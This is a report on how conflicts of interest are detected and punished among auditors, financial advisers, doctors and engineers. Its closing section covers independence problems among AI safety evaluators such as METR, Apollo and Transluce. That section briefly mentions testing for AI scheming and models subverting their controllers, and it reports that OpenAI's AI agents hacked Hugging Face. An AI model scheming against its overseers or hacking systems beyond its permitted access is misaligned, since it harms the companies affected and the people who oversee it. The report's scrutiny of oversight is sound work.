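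There are good reasons to leave many of these breaches unpunished. A junior auditor who inherits a few shares and forgets to sell them has broken the rule, but is unlikely to have changed an audit opinion because of them. A regulator that fined every firm for what it reported would soon receive fewer reports. The weakness is that the firms themselves decide which breaches matter. For the audits they led, all four firms concluded that none of the breaches had impaired their objectivity. In IESBA's terms they faced a self-interest threat, because a firm that found otherwise might have to give up the client.

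Some breaches surely remain hidden. Inspectors can check a file for an audit committee's approval, but they have no general view of an auditor's family investments. The firms rely heavily on what their staff declare. According to the PCAOB's 2024 staff paper on independence, firms that tested those declarations found that a high proportion of the managers and partners, who certify every year that they follow the rules, had left something out. KPMG's low total might therefore reflect better behaviour or weaker monitoring, and the PCAOB warns against comparing the firms.

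Case counts also depend on who runs the regulator. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left on 22 July 2025. Forman and Karageorge found that 31 of that year's 37 cases, and 98 per cent of the fines, came before she left. Auditors cannot have improved so quickly, and in any case investigations usually concern work done years earlier.

### The PCAOB since 2025

Williams resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. That spring the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new board members. The PCAOB's enforcement budget fell by 15 per cent that year. Forman and Karageorge expected the PCAOB to return to about 23 cases a year, with total fines of perhaps $1.5 million.

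The PCAOB's new board wants to look more at firms' quality-control systems and less at individual audits (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). But in June it proposed dropping some of the quality-control rules adopted in 2024, including a requirement for the largest firms to have an outsider evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November it divided its enforcement staff into five units, including one for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

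Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they reviewed at the four biggest firms in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in one year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. A firm can ask the board to remove findings from a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review what remains. The law keeps this whole exchange secret. Kramer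 suspects that the board removed some findings, though he admits that this is speculation. One of his reasons is that the board approved the four reports on different dates over nine weeks, having approved the previous year's on a single day.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms. Of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms, only one involved accounts that the company later had to correct. But corrections can take years to appear, and they were also rare when deficiency rates were higher. Abroad, regulators in 52 jurisdictions reported more problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The PCAOB still found faults in 66 per cent of the audits of American brokerage firms it reviewed (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits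 Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). The firms have probably improved somewhat, since their results were already getting better under the stricter board, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the latest fall in deficiency rates is real.

The regulators may also have a conflict of interest. Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, whose results improved the most. Kramer asks whether they recused themselves from any challenge by EY, and notes that neither body has said. He does not claim that they intervened on EY's behalf. Publishing a list of recusals, as an American heart guideline does, would answer his question without revealing anything about the inspection.

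### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

A good inspection result also means little if the firm knew which audits the inspectors would choose. In 2013 and 2014 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits it inspected, and the firm was under pressure to improve. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official, who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection. Over the next two years, a PCAOB employee who hoped to work at KPMG passed further lists to the firm.

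KPMG partners used the lists to review the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a partner who had been offered the latest list reported it. KPMG dismissed those involved and told the regulators. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered auditors who had shared answers to internal training exams.

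The PCAOB had no waiting period to stop its staff from moving straight to a firm they had inspected. Bank examiners have had one since 2005, though it would not have stopped an employee from leaking a list of audits due for inspection while applying for a job. The leak came to light because one person was willing to report colleagues. Inspections work best when the choice of files stays secret until the last moment, as it did in the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat. A regulator can also keep a few of the audits it inspects off every list and compare the results. If the listed audits are much cleaner than the others, the list has probably leaked.

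### PwC Australia's tax plans

From 2013, Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, advised the Australian Treasury on new laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. He signed confidentiality agreements and then shared the government's plans with colleagues. They used the information to approach companies that the laws would affect and offer them ways to reduce the impact.

One firm was helping to write a law while selling advice on how to get around it, so it needed a strict information barrier between the two teams, but Collins worked on both. The government also relied on his promise of confidentiality, because the Treasury could not see what he sent to colleagues.

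The law took effect in 2016, but the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax advisers, did not act until late 2022. It cancelled Collins's registration for two years and ordered PwC to train its staff in managing conflicts of interest, a trivial penalty for a firm of that size. In May 2023 the Australian Senate published internal emails showing that many more people had been involved. The chief executive resigned, and the firm removed several partners and sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

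Publicity damaged PwC much more than the regulator's order had, mostly because the government was an important customer and could stop buying from it. But publicity is not a dependable punishment, because the matter might have ended with a training course if the Senate had not obtained the emails.

### Advisers who keep working

The best data on what happens after a breach are about American financial advisers. FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck, lists each adviser's past employers, customer disputes and disciplinary history. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to follow every registered adviser from 2005 to 2015.

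About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, which here includes settled customer complaints, regulatory penalties, and dismissals after an allegation. About half of the advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs within a year, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. So roughly seven in ten were still working as advisers, at the same firm or a new one. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit further misconduct.

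The firms that hired them already tended to employ more people with records of misconduct. At some large firms, the share was over 15 per cent. Misconduct was also more common in places with more elderly and less educated residents, which suggests that some firms profit from customers who do not check for it. The data are an imperfect measure of misconduct, because a firm may settle a weak complaint when that is cheaper than fighting it, and many customers with good complaints never make one. The study also does not separate conflicts of interest from other misconduct, such as trading without permission.

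Still, the finding suggests that a public record is not enough to protect clients, because anyone could look up these advisers for free. Since 2022, FINRA has been able to make firms with an unusually bad history set money aside, which makes it more expensive to hire many advisers whom other firms have dismissed.

In July 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* compared the CFP Board's website, which invites people to find a trustworthy planner, with BrokerCheck, a public database. It found more than 6,300 planners with complaints or other problems that appeared on BrokerCheck but not on the board's site. The board had relied largely on planners to report their own problems. A task force it appointed recommended stronger enforcement later that year, and the board began checking planners against regulators' records and linking to those records from its site.

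This failure was worse than having no website, because savers who used the CFP Board's site had reason to think someone had already checked planners' records, and so might not have searched BrokerCheck themselves. An organisation that earns its income from certificate holders also has something to lose by telling the public about complaints against them.

### Commissions on British car loans

Most British car buyers who need a loan arrange it through the dealer. Until January 2021, many lenders let the dealer choose the interest rate within a range and paid more commission the higher it was. Few customers knew this. The FCA discovered the practice by collecting data on millions of loans. Inspectors could not have found it by looking for firms that broke the rules, because no rule then prohibited it and much of the industry did it. In 2019 the FCA estimated that the practice could add about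 £1,100 to the interest on a typical four-year loan of £10,000, and then banned it.

Customers with older loans went to court, and in October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that dealers owed their customers a duty of loyalty when arranging finance, so a commission was unlawful unless the customer had given informed consent. The UK Supreme Court reversed most of this in August 2025. It held that a dealer is a seller looking after its own interests, and that a buyer has no right to expect anything else. On that reasoning, a car dealer does not have the kind of conflict of interest an adviser has, because nobody is entitled to rely on the dealer's judgement about loans.

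But one of the three customers in the case, Marcus Johnson, still won because the court found his relationship with the lender unfair under consumer credit law. The lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 55 per cent of the total cost of the credit, and the paperwork was misleading about the tie between lender and dealer. The court ordered the lender to pay Johnson the commission of about £1,650, with interest.

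In October 2025 the FCA proposed a compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. It estimated that about 14 million loans would qualify, for an average of £700 each and £8.2 billion in total. It adopted final rules in March 2026. By comparison, the PCAOB has imposed about $112 million in fines in total. Compensation on this scale gives a company a much stronger reason than a fine does to look for conflicts in its own business. But it came up to 19 years after the loans were made, and it may fall on the wrong people, because lenders must pay it even though dealers chose the higher rates and kept the commission.

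## Detecting and punishing breaches in health care and engineering

Medical and engineering boards mostly wait for complaints. This works tolerably well when a surgeon arrives at work drunk, because people notice, but badly for conflicts of interest, which patients and the public seldom know about. Nobody inspects a sample of surgeons' operations every year to see whether money influenced the decision to operate.

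A patient whose doctor prescribes a second-best drug will probably never learn that the manufacturer paid the doctor. If the drug doesn't help, the cause could as plausibly be the illness as the doctor's judgement. Patients who are harmed complain about the harm, so the board records a case of poor care and may never ask who was paying the doctor.

Motive can be hard to establish even in an extreme case. The English breast surgeon Ian Paterson carried out unnecessary operations, including on private patients, for whom he earned a fee each time. A jury convicted him of wounding in 2017, and his sentence eventually reached 20 years. The prosecution told the jury that his motives were obscure and might have included money. It did not have to prove a motive, because the operations themselves were crimes.

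### The GMC's cases

Colleagues and employers are more likely than patients to know about a doctor's outside interests, but they report few doctors. The GMC made decisions on 13,465 concerns in 2025, according to its *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026). About 80 per cent came from members of the public and only 190 from employers. The GMC closed 12,146 without an investigation and opened 997 investigations. Tribunals held 160 new hearings that year, struck off 48 doctors and suspended 68.

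Fitness to Practise News (2026) reported on GMC research covering ten years of cases. Who made the referral was among the factors most strongly associated with severe outcomes, along with criminal convictions and the type and seriousness of the allegation.

The tribunal service published figures on types of allegation for the first time in 2026. It uses nine categories (Dean, *Third of sexual misconduct allegations against doctors at tribunals from colleagues*, 2026). The two largest were dishonesty, at 27.4 per cent, and sexual misconduct, at 17.8 per cent (RCS England, *Surgeons call for ‘national anonymous reporting’ as MPTS data shows colleagues were…*, 2026). A tribunal might well treat a concealed consulting contract as dishonesty, so these figures do not show how many cases began with a conflict of interest.

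The GMC produced an older count only because a Scottish doctor wrote to ask for it. He published its reply in Gordon (2014), *The GMC say “If you are in doubt about whether there is…”*. GMC staff had found 201 cases opened since 2007, roughly 29 a year, with an allegation about undeclared interests or interests affecting patient care. A brief search found only six in which an employer alleged that the doctor had failed to declare an interest to it. Three of the six reached a hearing, and the panel considered the allegation about the undeclared interest at only one of those hearings. The GMC explained that allegations often drop out before a hearing, for example because there is too little evidence.

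So the GMC had categories for these allegations more than a decade ago and could presumably publish yearly figures. Gordon had written because he confirmed at every annual appraisal that he had followed his health board's policy on conflicts. When he asked all the Scottish boards for their policies and registers, he found that many lacked one or both, so a doctor whose board had no policy could still truthfully sign the appraisal form.

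The best-known GMC case involving undeclared interests is that of Andrew Wakefield, lead author of a 1998 *Lancet* paper that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. He had not told the journal's editor that he was working for a lawyer preparing to sue the vaccine's makers, or that public legal aid was helping to pay for his research. Until the journalist Brian Deer revealed this in 2004, the journal's readers relied on Wakefield's judgement without knowing they had grounds for complaint. A GMC panel struck him off in 2010, partly over his undeclared interests and partly for subjecting children to invasive tests without proper ethical approval.

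### American medical boards

State medical boards also receive thousands of complaints, and their published categories make conflicts of interest similarly hard to identify. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* records 9,707 complaints and 364 disciplinary outcomes, of which 136 were for negligence or incompetence, 79 for general "unprofessional conduct" and 11 for fraud. The report has no category for conflicts of interest.

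The North Carolina Medical Board opened 3,938 cases in 2025 and took 230 public actions against licence holders, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Nearly 60 per cent of the new cases were mainly about poor care or prescribing. The report leaves out any type of allegation with fewer than ten cases, so there may have been a few about conflicts of interest, or none.

Some kickback cases probably appear under other headings. When a court convicts a doctor of taking kickbacks, the board can discipline the doctor for the conviction without investigating the payments itself. North Carolina's report lists 17 actions based on a felony conviction and 32 based on another state board's action, but doesn't give the original offences. American authorities could at least have counted kickbacks and conflicts of interest separately, because *Code List Basis for Action Individual*, an archived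 federal list of reasons for acting against someone, has a code for each.

### Paying insiders to sue

The US Justice Department gets much of its information from people inside companies. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and typically keeps 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Since 2010, a claim to a federal health programme that results from an illegal kickback has counted as false. A sales representative who arranges sham lectures for doctors has the evidence to sue and a strong financial reason to do so.

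Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such lawsuits in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the total. The department does not say how much of this came from kickbacks, and much of it may have had nothing to do with conflicts of interest, since the department's three main areas in health care were managed care, prescription drugs and unnecessary treatment.

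Courts disagree about how much the government has to prove in these cases. In 2018 the federal appeal court in Philadelphia required only a link between the kickback and the claim. In February 2025 the appeal court in Boston, in a case against the drug company Regeneron, interpreted "resulting from" to mean that the government must show the claim would not have included the drug without the kickback. In McMunigal's terms, this brings a risk rule closer to a harm rule. It also creates the difficulty of proof that risk rules are meant to avoid, because a doctor can almost always say that they would have prescribed the drug anyway. The government can still bring a case on another basis, such as a company's false statement that it had obeyed the kickback law.

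### Novartis and Insys

In July 2020 Novartis agreed to pay $678 million to the federal government and the states over lectures and dinners at which it paid doctors to speak about its drugs. It admitted that between 2002 and 2011 many of these events were social occasions at expensive restaurants, with little or no discussion of the drugs. Some never took place, though the speaker still received a fee. The settlement resolved a lawsuit that Oswald Bilotta, a former sales representative, had filed in 2011.

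Novartis was the only defendant. The doctors had accepted more than $100 million between them, but the settlement did not require any of them to repay it. The $678 million settlement was equal to about five days' sales for Novartis. The company had already paid $422.5 million in 2010 to settle earlier allegations, some of them about kickbacks, so the size of a settlement is a poor guide to how well it deters. The 2020 agreement also put strict limits on future speaker programmes, which may have done more to prevent kickbacks.

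Prosecutors treated Insys Therapeutics very differently. Insys sold Subsys, a fentanyl spray for cancer patients whose other medicines did not fully control their pain. It paid doctors speaking fees to prescribe the spray widely, including to patients without cancer, and executives compared what the company paid each doctor with the revenue from that doctor's prescriptions. In 2019 a jury in Boston convicted the founder, John Kapoor, and four other former executives and managers of racketeering conspiracy. Kapoor was sentenced to five and a half years, and the former chief executive, Michael Babich, who pleaded guilty, was sentenced to two and a half. Insys agreed to pay $225 million and filed for bankruptcy within a week.

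Doctors also went to prison. Jerrold Rosenberg, a pain specialist in Rhode Island who had taken about $188,000 in speaking fees, was sentenced to 51 months. In Manhattan, prosecutors charged five doctors in a single case in 2018 and won convictions against all of them.

The nature of the drug may explain much of the difference. Fentanyl can kill, whereas Novartis was promoting ordinary medicines, mostly for heart disease and diabetes, which many patients needed anyway. Insys staff had also lied to insurers about patients' diagnoses, and the company's records tied the payments to prescriptions. But both companies used the same method, and a doctor who took Novartis's money for a lecture that never happened had broken the same kickback law. Prosecuting thousands of doctors would cost far more than settling with one company. Unfortunately, this means a doctor who accepts a fee for a sham lecture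 faces little risk unless the drug is dangerous or the sums are large.

The Department of Health's inspector general warned in November 2020 that doctors who accept such fees can be liable, as well as the companies that pay them. Companies had reported paying doctors nearly $2 billion for speaking over the previous three years.

### Unreported payments

A company that fails to report a payment to Open Payments faces a fine of $1,000 to $10,000 for each one, up to $150,000 a year. If it knowingly leaves payments out, the fine is $10,000 to $100,000 for each one, up to $1 million a year, which is trivial for a large drug company. The 2010 law set these amounts, and the government raises them with inflation.

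The first settlement over unreported payments came in October 2020, six years after the first data appeared. The device maker Medtronic had paid for more than 100 social events at a South Dakota restaurant owned by Wilson Asfora, a neurosurgeon who used its products. Medtronic agreed to pay $8.1 million over the alleged kickbacks and $1.1 million for failing to report the payments properly. In this case, in which two fellow surgeons were the whistleblowers, the government also pursued the surgeon. In 2021 Asfora and two of his companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, partly over other alleged kickbacks, and he accepted a six-year exclusion from federal health programmes.

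American doctors don't have to report anything to Open Payments, so they can't be fined for gaps in it. They separately declare their interests to hospitals and journals, and hospitals could check these declarations against Open Payments without waiting for a complaint. Law firms already do something similar. According to Davis and Johnston, firms search internal databases for conflicts before accepting a client, and a lawyer who marries immediately tells the firm about the spouse's employer and investments.

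In Britain, the drug industry's own regulator handles complaints about companies' dealings with doctors. In 2023 the ABPI, the industry's trade association, suspended Novo Nordisk's membership for two years after a health professional complained about training courses on weight management. The company had sponsored the courses, but the advertising had not made its involvement clear enough. The professional could complain because the advertisements were public, whereas consulting contracts are usually private.

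### Opinions without penalties

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, the best-known body that considers conflicts of interest in engineering, has no power to punish anyone. It accepts the questioner's account of the facts without questioning witnesses or checking that events happened as described, then publishes its reasoning with the names removed. Its opinions show engineers how to apply the code but do not bind state licensing boards.

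In Case 82-6, for instance, the US government had hired an engineer to study why a dam had failed. The contractor who worked on the dam later claimed extra money from the government and wanted the same engineer as its expert witness. The board considered it unethical to accept, even though the engineer could argue that the first job was over and that an expert witness owes the court the truth, whoever is paying. The engineer had learned about the failure while working for the government, and the code forbids engineers to use such specialised knowledge for an opposing party without the former client's consent.

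That is useful advice for the next engineer who receives such an offer. But if this engineer had ignored it, NSPE's maximum penalty would have been expulsion from membership. The number of opinions about conflicts also doesn't indicate how common breaches are, because the board chooses questions partly for what they can teach.

### Engineering boards

Licensing boards can impose penalties, and several have precise rules on conflicts. In California, an engineer with a financial interest that may influence their judgement must disclose it in writing to the client or employer, and must offer to end the work if the client objects. Ontario's regulations define failure to disclose such an interest as professional misconduct. This includes taking payment from more than one party for the same service without telling those parties beforehand.

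It is hard to find out how often boards use these rules. Boards in Texas, California and Ontario publish individual disciplinary decisions, but their routine statistics do not show what share were based on a conflict of interest. Someone would have to read and classify the decisions, and many would be ambiguous. For example, an engineer who approves a weak beam to please a developer may appear in the records only as incompetent.

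The people best placed to complain often have no reason to. A client who pressures an engineer to write a lenient report is unlikely to report the engineer. On 23 June 2012, part of the roof of a shopping centre in Elliot Lake, Ontario, collapsed and killed two women. Robert Wood had inspected the building about ten weeks earlier and found it structurally sound. A public inquiry heard that he then removed material about leaks from his report at the owner's request. Salt water had been leaking through the roof and rusting the steel for decades. Wood's changes became widely known only because the roof collapsed and an inquiry obtained the documents. A court acquitted him of criminal negligence in 2017.

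The fines are also small compared with those in accountancy. Ontario's discipline committee can fine an engineer at most $5,000 (Canadian), though it can also revoke the engineer's licence. Losing it is a severe punishment for an engineer who signs designs for the public, but most American engineers are not licensed.

### British Columbia's superintendent

British Columbia has changed who oversees its professional bodies. From the early 2000s, the province increasingly relied on professionals hired by mining, forestry and property companies to judge whether projects met its environmental rules. Critics objected that the companies chose and paid these professionals, while the government had cut the staff who might have checked their work. The criticism grew after August 2014, when a mine waste dam at Mount Polley failed and released about 25 million cubic metres of water and waste into nearby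 lakes and streams. Nobody died. An expert panel blamed the design, which had not allowed for a weak layer beneath the dam.

A government review by the lawyer Mark Haddock made 121 recommendations in 2018, and the legislature passed the Professional Governance Act that November. The Act, which took full effect in February 2021, put a public superintendent over the bodies that regulate engineers, foresters, biologists and several other professions. The superintendent can audit these bodies, investigate how they perform and direct them to change. The government appoints lay members to their councils, and candidates for election must go through a merit-based nomination process.

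The Act also addresses the shortage of complaints by requiring professionals to report a colleague whose work may pose a risk of significant harm to the public or the environment, and by banning retaliation against anyone who reports. It lets the government require professionals to declare conflicts of interest before they do certain kinds of work.

These changes should make it harder for a professional body to ignore a complaint to protect its members. They do less to address the original criticism, because project owners still choose and pay the professionals, as Vale did at Brumadinho. The threshold of significant harm could also let a colleague stay silent about a conflict that has done no visible damage yet. There is no good comparison of decisions before and after the Act, so it is unclear whether professionals have become more willing to disappoint the companies that hire them.

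Discipline also remained slow. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, the professional body, finished its cases against three engineers over the Mount Polley dam in 2022, nearly eight years after it failed. The cases concerned the quality of the engineers' work and supervision. The body could not punish the client for choosing its own engineers.

### The four professions compared

| Profession | How breaches usually come to light | Who punishes | Heaviest sanction | Recent counts | Main gaps |
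|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Complaints; whistleblower lawsuits over payments | Tribunals and medical boards; US courts | Loss of licence; prison for kickbacks | UK, 2025: 13,465 concerns, 160 new hearings, 48 doctors struck off. US, 2025: over $5.7 billion under the False Claims Act | Published totals do not separate conflicts or kickbacks |
| Accountancy | Routine inspections; firms' own reports; tips | Audit regulators, the SEC and state boards | Loss of licence or a bar from audits | US, 2025: 37 PCAOB cases, about three to seven involving ethics or independence; 2 SEC cases, both about independence | Counts depend on classification; most breaches that firms report bring no public penalty |
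| Financial services | Examinations; customer complaints; whistleblowers | The SEC, FINRA and the FCA | Bar from the industry | FINRA: about $60 million in fines in 2024 and roughly 200 people barred a year | Totals do not separate conflicts; some people are barred for refusing to answer questions |
| Engineering | Complaints; inquiries after a failure | Licensing boards; societies can expel members | Loss of licence | No combined total | Boards' routine statistics do not separate conflicts; most US engineers have no licence |

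These figures count different things, including concerns about British doctors, penalties for American auditors and settlements with drug companies, so they cannot show which profession has the most conflicts of interest or handles them best. Only accountancy's figures give even a rough number of conflict cases.

The table shows a difference in who looks for breaches. Auditors and brokers can expect an inspection even if nobody complains. In American health care, the largest cases often start with an employee who has seen the payments and could receive a share of the money recovered. Engineering has neither routine inspections for conflicts nor a comparable reward for most insiders, so a low number of cases would be weak evidence of good behaviour.

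## Conflicts of interest among AI safety evaluators

AI safety evaluators need no licence, so they have even less reason to fear professional discipline than engineers do. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, choose their own evaluators and decide how much to show them. Some of the best-known evaluators refuse payment for the work and so avoid auditors' main conflict of interest. But they still depend on the developers for access to unreleased models and internal data, which nobody else can supply.

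### Who the evaluators are and who funds them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is probably the best-known AI safety evaluator. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI models behave, is also a non-profit.

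Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Its money has come from several sources. In December 2024 it was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). It has also developed tests under contract to the British government's AI institute and consulted for AI companies. It now offers monitoring software called Watcher.

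Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both (under their earlier names) among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo and the company Pattern Labs. The two government bodies don't depend on donors or clients, but they have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers, and their governments want other things from the same companies. In July 2025, for example, British ministers signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres.

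| Evaluator | Type | Main sources of money | A developer it has recently worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donations | Anthropic |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Donations | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Company | Grants, contracts, software | OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Company | Investors and customers | OpenAI |
| Accenture | Professional-services firm | Clients in many industries | Anthropic |
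| UK and US institutes | Government bodies | Taxes | OpenAI |

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

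### Free computing and other business

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text. METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI likewise pays for the computing that Transluce uses in its pilot, and provides equipment and workspace.

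Giving an evaluator free computing for the test itself is no more worrying than giving a visiting auditor a desk. But METR acknowledges that it also uses companies' tokens for its research and engineering, which makes them more like a gift. METR could probably buy ordinary tokens with its donations if it had to, but it could not buy access to a model that isn't on sale.

Other business between the two sides may matter more. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in clients trusting the models it is now helping to evaluate. Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend on it financially. Accenture, with yearly revenue of about $70 billion, does not, but Arthur Andersen did not depend on Enron either when measured by the firm's total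 revenue. The people who sell Claude projects at Accenture may care a great deal about Anthropic's goodwill even if losing it would hardly affect the firm as a whole.

Apollo Research has a different problem at OpenAI, where it may have to assess its own work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo will now assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert the people controlling them. An accountant would call this a self-review threat if the assessment covers methods that Apollo helped to improve. Apollo also learned from the earlier work how OpenAI trains its models, which is one good reason to choose it for the assessment.

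### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The clearest example of a funding conflict is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians and announced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed in its paper only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions.

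Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted this was a mistake. He said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back to check.

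In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. The harm was that readers in December could not weigh the 25 per cent score properly. A disclosure rule would have helped them only if it had stopped Epoch from signing the contract that bound it to keep quiet.

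### Donors with shares in the developers

Donations protect an evaluator's independence from the AI companies it evaluates only if the donors have no stake in those companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces money and staff among 12 evaluation groups that belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that has written a standard for such work. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund the evaluators. He asks how people would feel about this arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

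METR's early history shows how close an evaluator's ties to an AI developer can be. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, for which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had been an early investor in Anthropic, and its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. An auditor could not accept a comparable arrangement with a client's owners.

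Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors have since moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Such a donor no longer gets richer when the company does, but the charity has more to give away. His maps establish these connections but don't show that any donor softened a finding. Donors could also influence findings in the opposite direction. Many give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a group that depends on them has some reason to produce alarming results. Sceptics can therefore suspect METR either of going easy on Anthropic or of exaggerating the danger.

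METR's policy has a sensible test for these cases: whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the full details of a staff member's conflict. This is close to the accountants' third-party test. Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators should also apply it to their donors.

### Evaluators who change jobs

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Their time added up to that of about two and a half full-time staff, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites the disclosures METR published with its report.

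METR used the forum's checklist, which includes a question about whether any evaluator works for the developer at the same time. METR accurately answered "No", and went beyond the checklist by mentioning the talks. But the reader learns of them only after the work is over, whereas an audit firm should know in time to take the person off the audit. One person also makes up a large part of such a small team. A job at a company about to go public may come with shares, which would give the evaluator a reason to hope that investors like the report.

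The findings were not obviously what Anthropic wanted. METR concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, though the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

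A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. All this counts against the idea that METR wrote what its host wanted. It reveals little about the one evaluator, since a team's conclusions do not show what each member argued for.

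People also move from AI developers to evaluators. Bak-Coleman found that a researcher had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's document about the model. Neither person was necessarily still loyal to OpenAI, and someone who left in anger could be biased against it.

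Some ties are personal. METR was among the outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the centre where METR began and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. On that timing, she was not investigating her husband's organisation, but it does not show when he and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. Under accountants' rules, an auditor whose spouse joined a client's board would have to leave the audit.

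AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former developers are well suited to testing models. Both points are true, but a cardiologist might use similar arguments to defend ties to a heart valve manufacturer.

### Goodfire and the rival's investment

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as one of its four embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the shares, Anthropic owns part of a company with access to its main competitor's models.

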